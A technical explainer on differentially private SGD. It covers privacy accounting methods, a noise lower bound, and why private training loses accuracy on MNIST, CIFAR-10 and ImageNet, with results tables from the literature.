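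An ε of 9.34 allows one record to make an outcome up to about 11,000 times as likely, while an ε of 1.26 limits that factor to about 3.5. After 400 epochs, ε is 24.22 under strong composition and 2.55 under the moments accountant.

### How q, T and the dataset size trade against noise

Abadi and colleagues state the general result as their Theorem 1. There are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for any ε < c₁q²T, DP-SGD is (ε, δ)-private if

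σ ≥ c₂ · q · √(T ln(1/δ)) / ε

The hand calculation suggests that c₂ is about √2 when ε is small. Strong composition would require noise larger by a factor of order √ln(T/δ). The ratio q√T/σ also limits how far a pattern in a single record can rise above the noise during training, so the privacy guarantee is closely related to the model's inability to learn from one record alone.

The table shows how changes to the 2016 example affect ε when σ stays at 4, using the same approximation.

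| Change | q | T | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.23 |
| Four times as many steps | 0.01 | 40,000 | 2.52 |
| Twice as much data, same batch size and steps | 0.005 | 10,000 | 0.61 |
| Half the batch size, same steps | 0.005 | 10,000 | 0.61 |
| Half the batch size, same epochs | 0.005 | 20,000 | 0.86 |

Training longer raises ε fairly slowly, since four times as many steps only double it. Doubling the dataset halves ε without changing the noise on the average gradient, or allows half the σ at the same ε. Halving the batch also lowers ε, but it doubles the noise on the average gradient.

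These rules fail when σ is small. For a fixed number of epochs E, the number of steps is E/q, so Theorem 1 makes σ proportional to √q. Li and colleagues computed the required σ for a dataset of 50,000 examples, 50 epochs and ε = 3, and found that this square-root rule gives too little noise for small batches. A likely reason is that the approximation above replaces exp(1/σ²) − 1 with 1/σ², which at σ = 0.25 means replacing about 8.9 million with 16. A small batch rarely includes Alice's record, but when it does, weak noise leaves the record almost fully exposed.

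### Rényi differential privacy

Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, turned the moments accountant's internal bookkeeping into a privacy definition of its own. It uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions P and Q are. For an order a > 1,

D_a(P‖Q) = (1/(a − 1)) · ln E[ (P(x)/Q(x))^a ], with x drawn from Q

An algorithm has (a, ε)-Rényi differential privacy if the Rényi divergence of order a between its output distributions on any two adjacent datasets is at most ε. The divergence of order λ + 1 equals the log moment α(λ) divided by λ. Divergences of the same order add across steps. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a sensitivity of 1, the divergence is a/(2σ²), so n releases with noise σ have the same privacy guarantee as one release with noise σ/√n.

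Mironov argues for the change because a single pair (ε, δ) discards information. Gaussian noise satisfies a whole curve of such pairs, and an accountant that keeps only one of them after each step loses accuracy each time. A single pair also can't distinguish harmless failures from disastrous ones. An algorithm that publishes one random record in full meets the usual definition with δ = 1/N, but it has no Rényi guarantee at any order, because the published record would be impossible without that person's data, which makes the loss infinite.

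Mironov's conversion back to the usual definition, ε + ln(1/δ)/(a − 1), gives the same number as the moments accountant's tail bound. Later work improved this number. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019) analyzes the DP-SGD step, including its random sampling, directly in terms of Rényi differential privacy. Balle and colleagues and Canonne and colleagues introduced tighter conversions in 2020, according to *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024). The tighter conversion lowers ε in the hand calculation from 1.23 to about 1.01.

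Rényi accounting became standard in software. The accountant that McMahan and colleagues describe for TensorFlow Privacy uses q and σ to compute the Rényi divergence of one step, sums over the steps and converts the total to ε. They also keep a ledger of every sampling and noise event, so that someone can recompute ε if a tighter method appears after training. To meet a target ε, one can search for the σ that gives it. The total covers a single run, and tuning runs add further privacy loss. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) covers the definition, its composition rule and the Gaussian mechanism in a proof assistant, which checks proofs by computer.

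### Numerical accountants

Markov's inequality is simple but gives a loose bound on ε. In the approximation used above, the 2016 run has the same log moments as a single Gaussian release on the full dataset with noise multiplier σ/(q√T), which happens to be 4 again. The exact ε of that single release at δ = 10⁻⁵ is about 0.93, so the 1.23 from Markov's inequality is about a third too high.

Avoiding the waste requires the full distribution of the privacy loss. Steinke gives the exact condition for (ε, δ)-privacy:

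E[ max(0, 1 − exp(ε − c)) ] ≤ δ

Outputs with a loss below ε contribute nothing, and those above it count only for the excess. A numerical accountant computes the loss distribution of one step on a fine grid. It then uses the fast Fourier transform to combine T copies of this distribution quickly, and finds the smallest ε that satisfies the condition.

A finite grid introduces rounding errors, which need to be bounded. In *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism*, Koskela, Jälkö and colleagues (2020) derived strict upper and lower bounds for the DP-SGD step. In *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT*, Koskela and Honkela (2021) extended the method to runs whose steps have different settings. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) introduced the accountant that Li and colleagues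 used to recheck their fine-tuning runs.

Li and colleagues chose σ by Rényi accounting, so the same runs show how much the newer method improves on it. SST-2 and MNLI are sentence-classification datasets, and Persona-Chat is a collection of dialogues.

| Dataset | Rényi accounting | Numerical composition | Central limit approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 3 | 2.41 | 1.73 |
| MNLI | 3 | 2.75 | 2.52 |
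| Persona-Chat | 3 | 2.73 | 2.54 |
| SST-2 | 8 | 6.69 | 4.33 |
| MNLI | 8 | 7.15 | 5.83 |
| Persona-Chat | 8 | 7.13 | 6.00 |

Numerical composition lowers ε by 8 to 20%. The last column treats the total privacy loss as exactly Gaussian, an approximation based on the central limit theorem, which applies after very many steps. Its values are the lowest, but they aren't guarantees. For SST-2, the approximation gives an ε of 4.33, compared with 6.69 from the numerical method, and Li and colleagues note that it tends to underestimate the true ε.

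The gain is modest compared with the sevenfold drop in ε from 9.34 to 1.26 in 2016. Where the upper and lower bounds on ε nearly coincide, a better proof can't lower it much further for the same algorithm and attacker. A much lower ε would require changing the training run or assuming a weaker attacker.

### A floor under the noise

However large the dataset, σ can't be made arbitrarily small, at least against the attacker that the standard analysis assumes. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) prove this in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, although Theorem 1 might seem to imply otherwise. Their attacker sees the noisy update at every step and knows everyone's clipped gradients except Alice's. Subtracting the known gradients leaves only noise, plus Alice's clipped gradient in whichever batch contained her if she is present.

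Their main theorem covers one epoch of M steps with shuffled batches, in which each record appears exactly once. Most implementations also shuffle, but they commonly report an ε that assumes Poisson sampling. After rescaling, the attacker has M draws from normal distributions with standard deviation 1. All have mean 0 if Alice is absent, but one has mean 1/σ if she is present and her gradient reaches the clipping norm. The largest of M noise draws is typically a little below √(2 ln M). If 1/σ is larger than √(2 ln M), Alice's draw tends to stand out, and the attacker can check whether any draw exceeds 1/σ. For M = 5,000, this test then raises a false alarm at most 10% of the time and misses Alice at most half the time.

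Ertan and van Dijk express the result with a quantity κ, which measures how far the attacker's best combination of false alarms and misses is from random guessing. The two error rates add up to 1 for a guesser, and to 1 − √2 · κ for the best attacker. They prove that

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

At M = 5,000, the second inequality limits the sum of the error rates to at most 0.55. The threshold for σ falls very slowly as the dataset grows. With batches of 256, it is about 0.24 for ImageNet and still 0.17 for LAION-5B, which has 5.8 billion captioned images. Poisson sampling has the same threshold but multiplies the bound on κ by 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, because a record has roughly a 1/e chance of never entering a batch during the epoch.

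The theorem is weaker than the paper's title implies. Abadi and colleagues used σ between 2 and 8 on MNIST, and McMahan and colleagues suggest that a value near 1 typically gives reasonable privacy, so the theorem rules out noise levels that few people would have tried. Staying above the threshold is also far from enough to ensure privacy. For batches of 128 from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small color photographs, the threshold is 0.29. According to an independent privacy accountant for shuffled batches, ε at that noise level is at least 19.5 after one epoch and at least 219 after 25.

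Ertan and van Dijk also argue that noise at the threshold already hurts accuracy badly. The accuracy of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs with batches of 128 fell from 80.1% to 40.4%. With batches of 512, it fell only from 70.5% to 59.8%, even though the threshold was slightly higher, at 0.33. The larger batch lowers the noise-batch ratio, σ/B, and the theorem sets no lower bound on that ratio. They tuned the optimizer without noise and kept those settings for the private runs, which probably makes the accuracy losses look worse than necessary.

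The proof covers one epoch. More epochs can only help the attacker, so the bound still applies to longer training, but nobody has worked out how quickly κ grows over many epochs. The proof also doesn't cover weaker attackers, such as one who sees only the finished model or doesn't know everyone else's gradients. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumed attacker, not to DP-SGD as an algorithm.

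## Why DP-SGD worked on MNIST

DP-SGD first succeeded convincingly on MNIST, where Abadi and colleagues lost little more than one percentage point of accuracy at ε = 8. It worked partly because handwritten digits are much easier to learn from noisy gradients than most images are.

### The 2016 experiment

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 28 × 28 grayscale pictures of single digits. Abadi and colleagues first reduced each image's 784 pixel values to 60 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the images vary most. Since PCA uses the private images, it needs noise too. They took a random sample of images, scaled each to length 1, multiplied every pair of pixel values within each image to form a 784 × 784 matrix, and summed these matrices. Adding or removing one image changes the sum by at most 1 in Frobenius norm, so they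 could apply the Gaussian mechanism to it and take the main directions of the noisy result. This step adds to the total privacy loss.

The 60 numbers went into a single hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. An output layer then scored the ten digits. The network had about 71,000 parameters. Abadi and colleagues used batches of 600, clipped each layer's gradient at 4, and lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.052 over the first 10 epochs.

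With σ at 8, 4 and 2, the network reached 90%, 95% and 97% test accuracy at ε = 0.5, 2 and 8, compared with 98.3% without privacy. The loss was small only at ε = 8, the weakest of the three privacy guarantees, where the network misclassified 300 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with about 170 without privacy and 1,000 at ε = 0.5.

Abadi and colleagues also report 90% accuracy at ε = 0.25, but with δ = 0.01. A δ that large would allow an algorithm to publish about 600 of the images in full, so the result at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ is more meaningful.

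In the private runs, training accuracy stayed close to test accuracy, while in ordinary training the gap widened with every epoch. This fits the privacy guarantee, which limits how much any one image can affect the network and so keeps it from learning the peculiarities of individual images.

The 2016 network had no convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and reuse the same weights at every position. Later papers sometimes describe it as convolutional anyway. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, list its 95% accuracy under that heading in their comparison of earlier results. Abadi and colleagues' code couldn't compute per-example gradients for convolutions, so for color photographs they used convolutional layers trained beforehand on public images and left them unchanged.

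### Convolutional networks trained end to end

TensorFlow Privacy later included an example that trains every layer of a convolutional network privately on raw MNIST pixels, without PCA. The network has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, a layer of 32 units, and an output layer. It has about 26,000 parameters, a little over a third as many as the 2016 network. *Tutorials*, a page of the library's documentation, gives the network's average accuracy over 10 runs. The table compares the two networks at δ = 10⁻⁵.

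| Network | ε | σ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer with PCA (2016) | 0.5 | 8 | 90% |
| | 2 | 4 | 95% |
| | 8 | 2 | 97% |
| | No privacy | 0 | 98.3% |
| Convolutional (TensorFlow Privacy) | 1.19 | 1.3 | 95.0% |
| | 3.01 | 1.1 | 96.6% |
| | 7.10 | 0.7 | 97.0% |
| | No privacy | 0 | 99.0% |

The convolutional network reached 95% accuracy at a lower ε, but its batch size and clipping norm also differed, so the architecture may not explain all of the improvement. At the high-ε end of the range, convolutions barely changed the private accuracy, which stayed at 97%, even though they raised the non-private accuracy by 0.7 points.

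### Bounded activations

Changing the hidden units recovered much of the remaining lost accuracy. In *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues (2020) trained the same small network and found that, under DP-SGD, the first layer's activations (the outputs of its units) grew to about three times their length in ordinary training. A weight's gradient is the activation entering it multiplied by an error signal from the layers above. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so they can produce very long gradients, and clipping then removes more of each one.

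Papernot and colleagues replaced ReLU with a tempered sigmoid:

φ(x) = s / (1 + e^(−τx)) − o

Here s sets the height of the curve, τ (the inverse temperature) sets its steepness, and o shifts it down. The output lies between −o and s − o. With s = 2, τ = 2 and o = 1, the formula gives the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), whose output lies between −1 and 1.

In the output layer, for example, tanh limits the size of the gradient. This layer receives the activations of 32 units, and with tanh their combined length is at most √32. The error signal, which is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, has a length of at most √2. The gradient for the output weights therefore has a length of at most √2 · √32 = 8, whereas with ReLU it has no limit. Papernot and colleagues prove a similar bound for a classifier with a logistic loss, where the limit is also proportional to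 τ. DP-SGD still needs clipping, because 8 is well above the clipping norms of 1 to 1.5 in the TensorFlow Privacy example.

At ε = 2.93, the best tempered sigmoid reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ReLU. Without privacy, ReLU and tanh both reached 99.0%, so replacing ReLU recovered 1.5 of the 2.4 points lost to privacy. Papernot and colleagues tuned the two versions separately, which makes the comparison fair. In their search over s, τ and o, the best tenth of the combinations averaged s = 1.97, τ = 2.27 and o = 1.15. These values are close enough to tanh that one can use it without tuning the three parameters.

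This helps, but the reason is less certain. Halving the length of every gradient changes nothing if clipping still shortens them all to length C. The benefit must therefore come from changes in the relative sizes of gradients, between examples or between layers, or from gradients that are now short enough not to be clipped. Papernot and colleagues found that tanh brought activations back to roughly their non-private length, which fits their explanation, but they did not measure these effects separately.

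### Tuning a private network

Abadi and colleagues varied one setting at a time around a reference run with σ = 4 and stopped each run when ε reached 2. As a tuning procedure, their findings come to this:

1. Shrink the input. Accuracy changed little with the number of PCA dimensions and was best at 60. Leaving PCA out cost about 2 points and made training almost ten times slower.
2. Pick a generous width. Adding hidden units did not lower accuracy, and a wider network helped when there was only time for a few epochs. A second hidden layer did worse than one layer with PCA.
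3. Set the batch size near √N, which is about 245 for MNIST. Smaller batches allow more epochs at the same ε, while larger ones reduce the noise on the average gradient.
4. Set the learning rate near 0.05. Anything from 0.01 to 0.07 worked about as well. A higher rate for the first few epochs helped slightly, and a very low final rate was unnecessary.
5. Set C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.
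6. Balance σ against training time, since more noise per step allows more steps at the same ε. Lowering σ during the run brought no significant gain in early trials.

Batch size and σ had the largest effects. Surprisingly, widening the network did not reduce accuracy, even though DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter and so adds more noise in total to a wider network. Abadi and colleagues suggested that larger networks might tolerate noise better, but left the question open. Papernot and colleagues took the opposite view and kept their network small. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, had already trained a network with 431,000 parameters, about sixteen times as many as Papernot's, to 97.5% on MNIST at an ε of about 6. The larger size did no obvious harm. De and colleagues later found that large networks do better under DP-SGD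 than researchers had believed.

The √N rule has not held up. Abadi and colleagues kept σ and the learning rate fixed while they changed the batch size, and Tramèr and Boneh show that adjusting both removes most of the effect. By the square-root rule that follows from Theorem 1, a batch k times as large needs about √k times the σ for the same ε and number of epochs. Compare k steps at batch size B and learning rate η with one step at batch size kB and learning rate kη. With C = 1, the variance that the noise adds to each parameter is

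k small steps: k · η²σ²/B²

one large step: (kη)² · (√k · σ)² / (kB)² = k · η²σ²/B²

The two are equal. If the gradients change little over k steps, the weights also move about the same distance along them. In Tramèr and Boneh's runs, the training curves on MNIST were almost identical for batch sizes from 512 to 4,096. The argument fails for very small batches, as the square-root rule does.

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, reverses the procedure. It starts with the largest batch and the most epochs the hardware can handle, then chooses C, computes the noise multiplier σ from the target ε instead of searching for it, and spends the remaining effort tuning the learning rate. To save computation, one can tune with a smaller batch, then raise σ and B by the same factor to keep their ratio constant.

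Abadi and colleagues tried up to a hundred settings. To account for the search's privacy cost, they cite a theorem that would let one compare 6,700 settings at ε = 4 for the validation set. But as they state it, the theorem requires about 130 million training runs, given their values for its other constants and a 1 in 100 chance that a random setting is good enough. It therefore can't describe the search they carried out. Tramèr and Boneh point out that most later papers leave this cost out of the reported ε, and they leave it out of their own.

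### Why the digits tolerate noise

Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, is a good comparison because it has the same number of training images and the same image format as MNIST, and ten classes of equal size. Tramèr and Boneh trained the tanh network on both datasets at ε = 3, with many combinations of settings.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on fixed features, no privacy | 99.3% | 91.5% |
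| Convolutional network, no privacy | 99.2% | 90.1% |
| Convolutional network, ε = 3, best settings | 98.1% | 86.0% |
| Convolutional network, ε = 3, median settings | 97.4% | 83.6% |
| Convolutional network, ε = 3, worst settings | 86.1% | 20.2% |

Training with DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on MNIST and 4.1 points on Fashion-MNIST. Poor tuning also did far less harm on MNIST, where the median result was within a point of the best.

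One explanation is that the useful features of a digit are easy to obtain. The top row of the table comes from a linear classifier on handcrafted features, which a fixed formula computes without learning from the data. On MNIST, this classifier matches the convolutional network. In the 2016 experiments, Abadi and colleagues replaced PCA with a random projection, which mixes the pixels arbitrarily, and the network still reached about 92.5% accuracy. These results are direct evidence that MNIST needs little feature learning. A reasonable inference is that this makes MNIST tolerant of noise, because a private network has less to learn from its noisy gradients.

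The small difference in accuracy between simple and deep models explains less of DP-SGD's success on MNIST than it seems to. Without privacy, the 2016 network with one hidden layer came within a percentage point of convolutional networks on MNIST, so Abadi and colleagues gave up little by not using convolutions. But on Fashion-MNIST, where the simple model does at least as well as the deep one, privacy reduces accuracy by almost four times as much as on MNIST. A small difference lets researchers use a simple model but doesn't ensure that the model will train well with noise.

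A network also needs few steps to learn most of MNIST. In the *Tutorials* example, the network reached 77.4% accuracy after one epoch of 234 steps and 87.7% after two, when ε was 1.11. Gaining another 9 points took 58 more epochs and raised ε to 3.01.

Tramèr and Boneh tested why training speed matters by training each model at two learning rates, with and without noise. On MNIST the rates were 0.5, which is close to the best for training with noise, and 8, which is close to the best without it. At the high rate, noise badly damaged accuracy. At the low rate, training progressed at about the same pace with or without noise, because the noise averages out over many small steps. A private run therefore has to take small steps, and its accuracy depends on how much the model can improve before using up the privacy budget ε. Tramèr and Boneh compared models on the same dataset and did not test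 why one dataset is easier than another, but the same reasoning should apply.

The number of examples per class is the only factor researchers have tested by varying it on MNIST itself. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. The network still recognized 97% of the eights without privacy, but only 77% with DP-SGD at ε = 6.23. Its accuracy on the digit 2 fell only from 99% to 98%. With only 50 eights, the private network failed to learn the digit at all. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports an even larger effect on another unbalanced version of MNIST, where privacy lowered accuracy by about 7 points on the common digits and about 68 points on the rare digit 8.

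This again reflects the disadvantage of rare examples. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's setup, an average batch of 256 contained about 28 images of each common digit but only two or three eights. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on the eights only to 93%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from combining them. Because the eights were both few in number and a small share of the data, the experiment can't separate those two effects. Fashion-MNIST, with 6,000 images in every class, also shows that having many examples is not enough by itself.

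The low variation within each MNIST class probably also helped. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang looked for test images that a network classifies correctly largely because of one training image. They trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of MNIST and compared those trained with a given image to those trained without it. They found 35 pairs in which a memorized training image clearly helped networks classify a test image, compared with 1,015 in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They attribute the difference to the low variation among MNIST digits and the large number of examples of each.

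DP-SGD prevents this kind of learning from a single image, so the count gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost as a result. The 35 pairs involve 33 test images, or 0.33% of the test set. Even if a private network got all of them wrong, they would account for less than a third of the 1.1 points lost at ε = 3. Influences below Feldman and Zhang's threshold could add to that, but most of the loss on MNIST probably comes from noise, clipping and the limited number of steps. In CIFAR-100, the pairs involve 8.88% of the test images, so a private network could lose far more accuracy this way.

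## Why accuracy fell on harder images

DP-SGD lowered accuracy far more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. CIFAR-10's 50,000 small color photographs show ten kinds of things, such as ships, cats and dogs, in varying poses, colors and settings. Abadi and colleagues reached 67%, 70% and 73% test accuracy at ε = 2, 4 and 8, against about 80% without privacy. Even at ε = 8, the drop was about 7 points, compared with 1.3 on MNIST.

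That difference is only part of the loss. Without privacy, the same small convolutional network could reach about 86% when all its layers were trained on CIFAR-10. The baseline was lower because Abadi and colleagues took the convolutional layers from a network trained on CIFAR-100, which they treated as public, and retrained only the upper layers. The best non-private networks of the time reached about 96.5%.

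Training every layer privately was even harder. In 2020, Papernot and colleagues reached 66.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 7.53 without any public data, slightly below what Abadi and colleagues had achieved at a stricter ε = 2 with layers pretrained on public data.

### Fixed features beat deep networks

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether a private model would do better if it didn't have to learn its own features. They used ScatterNet, a fixed formula that measures how strongly each part of an image matches wavelets, which are short wave-like patterns, at eight angles. It then measures the results in the same way. This turns the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image into 15,552 numbers that change little when the image shifts or rotates slightly. The formula treats each image separately, so it adds nothing to the privacy loss.

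A linear classifier trained on these numbers with DP-SGD reached 66.2% at ε = 2.6. That matches the accuracy of Papernot and colleagues' deep network, but the factor e^ε is about 13 instead of 1,860. At ε = 3, the linear classifier reached 67.0%, and a small convolutional network on top of the same features reached 69.3%. The linear classifier was also less sensitive to tuning. Even with the worst settings Tramèr and Boneh tried, it reached 59.5% at ε = 3, slightly above the 59.2% that a convolutional network trained on pixels reached with its best settings.

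The fixed features also limit accuracy. Even without privacy, the linear classifier reaches only 71.1%, so a deep network must outperform it once ε is large enough.

### Why noise favors good features

The linear classifier's smaller size does not seem to explain why it wins. It has 155,000 weights against 551,000 for the convolutional network, but a convolutional network with 168,000 weights did about as well as the larger one. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the linear classifier won even though it had more weights than the convolutional network.

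Tramèr and Boneh trace the advantage to the learning rate. With C = 1, the noise from T steps displaces each weight by about

η · σ · √T / B

Cutting the learning rate η tenfold therefore shrinks the displacement tenfold, but it shrinks every useful move by the same factor. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate with noise was about a tenth of the best rate without it. As on MNIST, noise hardly slowed training at the low rate. The models with fixed features learned much faster at that rate, even without noise, so they got further before the privacy budget ran out.

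This also suggests why the same noise does more harm on a harder dataset. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor, 2026) reports the ratio of the average gradient's length to the noise's length during the first epoch at ε = 4. With batches of 4,096, the ratio was 1.75 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.20 on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images but 100 classes. The network and the noise were the same, so the difference is entirely due to a weaker gradient. The absolute ratios look too high, because the noise figures imply that C was 1, and the reported CIFAR-10 gradient is longer than an average of gradients clipped to that length could be.

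*Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, for a two-layer convolutional network trained on simplified images. Each image has one part that depends on its label, such as the wheel of a car, and one that doesn't, such as the background. Let R be the length of the first part, as a vector, divided by the length of the second. With n training images, private training learns the first part if n·ε·R is above a threshold and a second condition, which doesn't involve ε, also holds. When the first condition is stricter, halving ε requires doubling either the number of images or R. The proof leaves out clipping, so it describes DP-SGD only roughly.

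### More private data, or features from public images

Tramèr and Boneh then enlarged CIFAR-10 with up to 500,000 similar images from the web to measure how much more private data a deep network needs to outperform the fixed features. They trained at ε = 3, though the true guarantee may be slightly weaker because a model trained on CIFAR-10 had labeled the extra images. The convolutional network needed about ten times the original amount of data. A larger dataset allows more steps at the same σ and ε, so a network that learns slowly can train long enough to catch up. A hospital usually can't collect ten times as much data, though a company with millions of users might.

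Using public images was a much easier way to improve accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh trained a private linear classifier on features from a network trained on CIFAR-100, and it reached 80.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2. Abadi and colleagues had reached 67% with the same public dataset and ε, so Tramèr and Boneh's stronger network probably explains most of the 13-point gain. They also used a network that had learned from ImageNet photographs without their labels. A private linear classifier trained on its features reached 92.7% at ε = 2, about 2 points below the same classifier trained without privacy.

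These results are partly due to a favorable choice of datasets. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both consist of photographs of everyday objects and animals, so features learned on one work well on the other. In practice, there may be no public dataset that similar to the private data.

### Groups that lose the most accuracy

Average accuracy also hides how unevenly the losses fall. Besides the MNIST experiment with few eights, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found larger losses for rare groups in tasks closer to real use:

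- For gender classification, they trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. DP-SGD lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces.
- For judging whether tweets were positive or negative, they used 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. At ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99, the private models learned the first group almost perfectly but lost far more accuracy than the non-private model on the second.
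- For sorting photographs of plants and animals into eight broad classes, they used between 1,119 and 20,574 images per class. At ε = 4.67, the private model nearly matched the non-private one on large classes and did much worse on small ones.

The tweet experiment is the least realistic, because most of the tweets had an added emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the group, which made the task easier. Group size isn't the only cause of the accuracy loss. Reptiles were among the rarer animal classes, yet the private model classified them well. In a test that split faces by age, gender and skin color, the groups with the lowest accuracy without DP-SGD tended to lose the most with it.

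Gradient lengths on MNIST show why DP-SGD learns a rare class slowly. Without clipping or noise, the average gradient length began at 12 for the rare eights and below 3 for the common digits, and all of them fell below 1 within 10 epochs. Under DP-SGD with C = 1, the average for the common digits fell from 23 to 11, while the average for the eights reached 170 and was still 110 after 60 epochs. Clipping at 1 therefore removes about 99% of the rare class's gradient. The remainder is similar in size to the noise, so the network corrects its mistakes on eights very slowly. Across the privacy levels that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested, the accuracy gap between the rare digit and the common one was at least 20 points, compared with less than 3 without privacy.

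The usual remedies for unbalanced data conflict with the privacy guarantee. Counting each rare image's clipped gradient twelve times to offset a 12-to-1 imbalance means that one image can change the sum by 12C, so the same guarantee needs twelve times as much noise. Larger batches narrowed the gap in the MNIST experiments, but they raised ε because the noise multiplier stayed fixed.

### Why batch normalization has to go

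Deep image networks brought a separate problem. Most of them relied on batch normalization, which keeps the values inside a network in a range where training works well. For each unit, it computes

x̂ = (x − m) / s

where x is the unit's value for one image, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of its values over the whole batch. If three images give values of 1, 2 and 3, the third becomes 1.22. Adding a fourth image with a value of 10 raises m to 4 and s to 3.54, and the third image's value becomes −0.28. Its gradient changes as well, although the image itself is the same.

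Clipping each gradient no longer limits one image's effect on the sum to C. In a batch of 256, removing one image would remove its own gradient and could also change the other 255 clipped gradients by up to 2C each. The sum could therefore change by as much as 511C, and the noise would have to grow 511-fold. A trained network also stores running averages of m and s, which are computed from the private images without any added noise.

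The common replacement for batch normalization is group normalization. It divides a layer's channels (the outputs of its filters) into groups and normalizes each group using the mean and standard deviation of that group within a single image.

Another option is to normalize each channel with a mean and variance estimated once over the whole dataset, with noise added, which uses a small part of the privacy budget. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri et al., 2026) compared this with group normalization on a small convolutional network with ScatterNet features. At ε = 3 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 55.2% without normalization, 66.5% with the best form of group normalization and 68.3% with the noisy dataset-wide estimates.

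### What each change added in 2022

De and colleagues used a 40-layer wide residual network to challenge the belief that large networks are unsuited to DP-SGD. In a residual network, a standard design, each block of layers adds a correction to its input. They trained the network from scratch on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8, kept another 5,000 for validation, and made five changes one after another.

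| Change, added to those above it | Validation accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: no normalization, batches of 256 | 50.8% | |
| Group normalization with 16 groups | 66.3% | 15.5 |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% | 3.7 |
| Weight standardization | 71.2% | 1.2 |
| Gradients averaged over 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% | 7.2 |
| Averaging the weights over training steps | 79.7% | 1.3 |

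Weight standardization rescales each filter's weights to a mean of zero and a fixed variance, which doesn't require the private data. Its gain is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is the least certain of the five. Adding the five changes in a different order might also divide the 28.9 points differently.

Training on one randomly cropped or mirrored version of each image per step usually improves accuracy in ordinary training, but it lowered accuracy under DP-SGD. De and colleagues think that the random alterations make the gradient more variable, so training needs more steps than the budget allows. Averaging the gradient over 16 altered copies of each image removes much of that variation.

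The final network classified only 81.5% of its training images correctly, while networks of this type reach over 95% on new images without privacy, so overfitting was not the main difficulty. De and colleagues therefore removed the usual safeguards against overfitting and looked for changes that would speed up learning. Their reasoning agrees with Tramèr and Boneh's explanation, although the two papers reach opposite conclusions about deep networks.

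For the official test, they used batches of 16,384 images on average, about a third of the dataset, and 32 copies of each image. Each step therefore computed about 524,000 gradients. The network reached 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8, almost 10 points above the previous record. At ε = 3, it reached 70.7%, compared with 69.3% for the fixed wavelet features. At ε = 1, the fixed features were more accurate, at 60.3% compared with 56.8%, because a deep network can't learn enough under a tight privacy budget to improve on them.

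ImageNet was harder still. De and colleagues trained a 50-layer network from scratch on 1.27 million images and reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8. This was a large improvement on the best earlier result, 6.9% at ε = 13.2, but the network still misclassified about two in three images.

With a different network pretrained on JFT-4B, an internal dataset of 4 billion labeled images, accuracy on ImageNet rose to 86.7% at ε = 8 and was still 83.8% at ε = 0.5. Fine-tuning the same network without privacy gave 88.5%, so once the network had good features, private training at ε = 8 lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The privacy guarantee covers only the ImageNet images, not the 4 billion used for pretraining.

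### The best results of 2025 and 2026

The table lists CIFAR-10 results at similar values of ε. The networks and privacy accountants differ between rows, so accuracy differences of about one percentage point mean little.

| Method | Public information | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper layers only (2016) | CIFAR-100 | | 67% | | 70% | 73% |
| Wavelet features and a small network (2020) | None | 60.3% | 67.2% | 69.3% | | |
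| Wide residual network (2022) | None | 56.8% | 65.9% | 70.7% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Updating selected weights (2026) | None | 64.4% | | 71.1% | | 72.8% |
| Noise on the network's outputs (2026) | Labels of the private images | 83.0% | | | 88.2% | |
| Wide residual network (2022) | ImageNet | 94.7% | 95.4% | | 96.1% | 96.7% |
| Synthetic features (2025) | Pretrained encoder | | | | | 97.0% |

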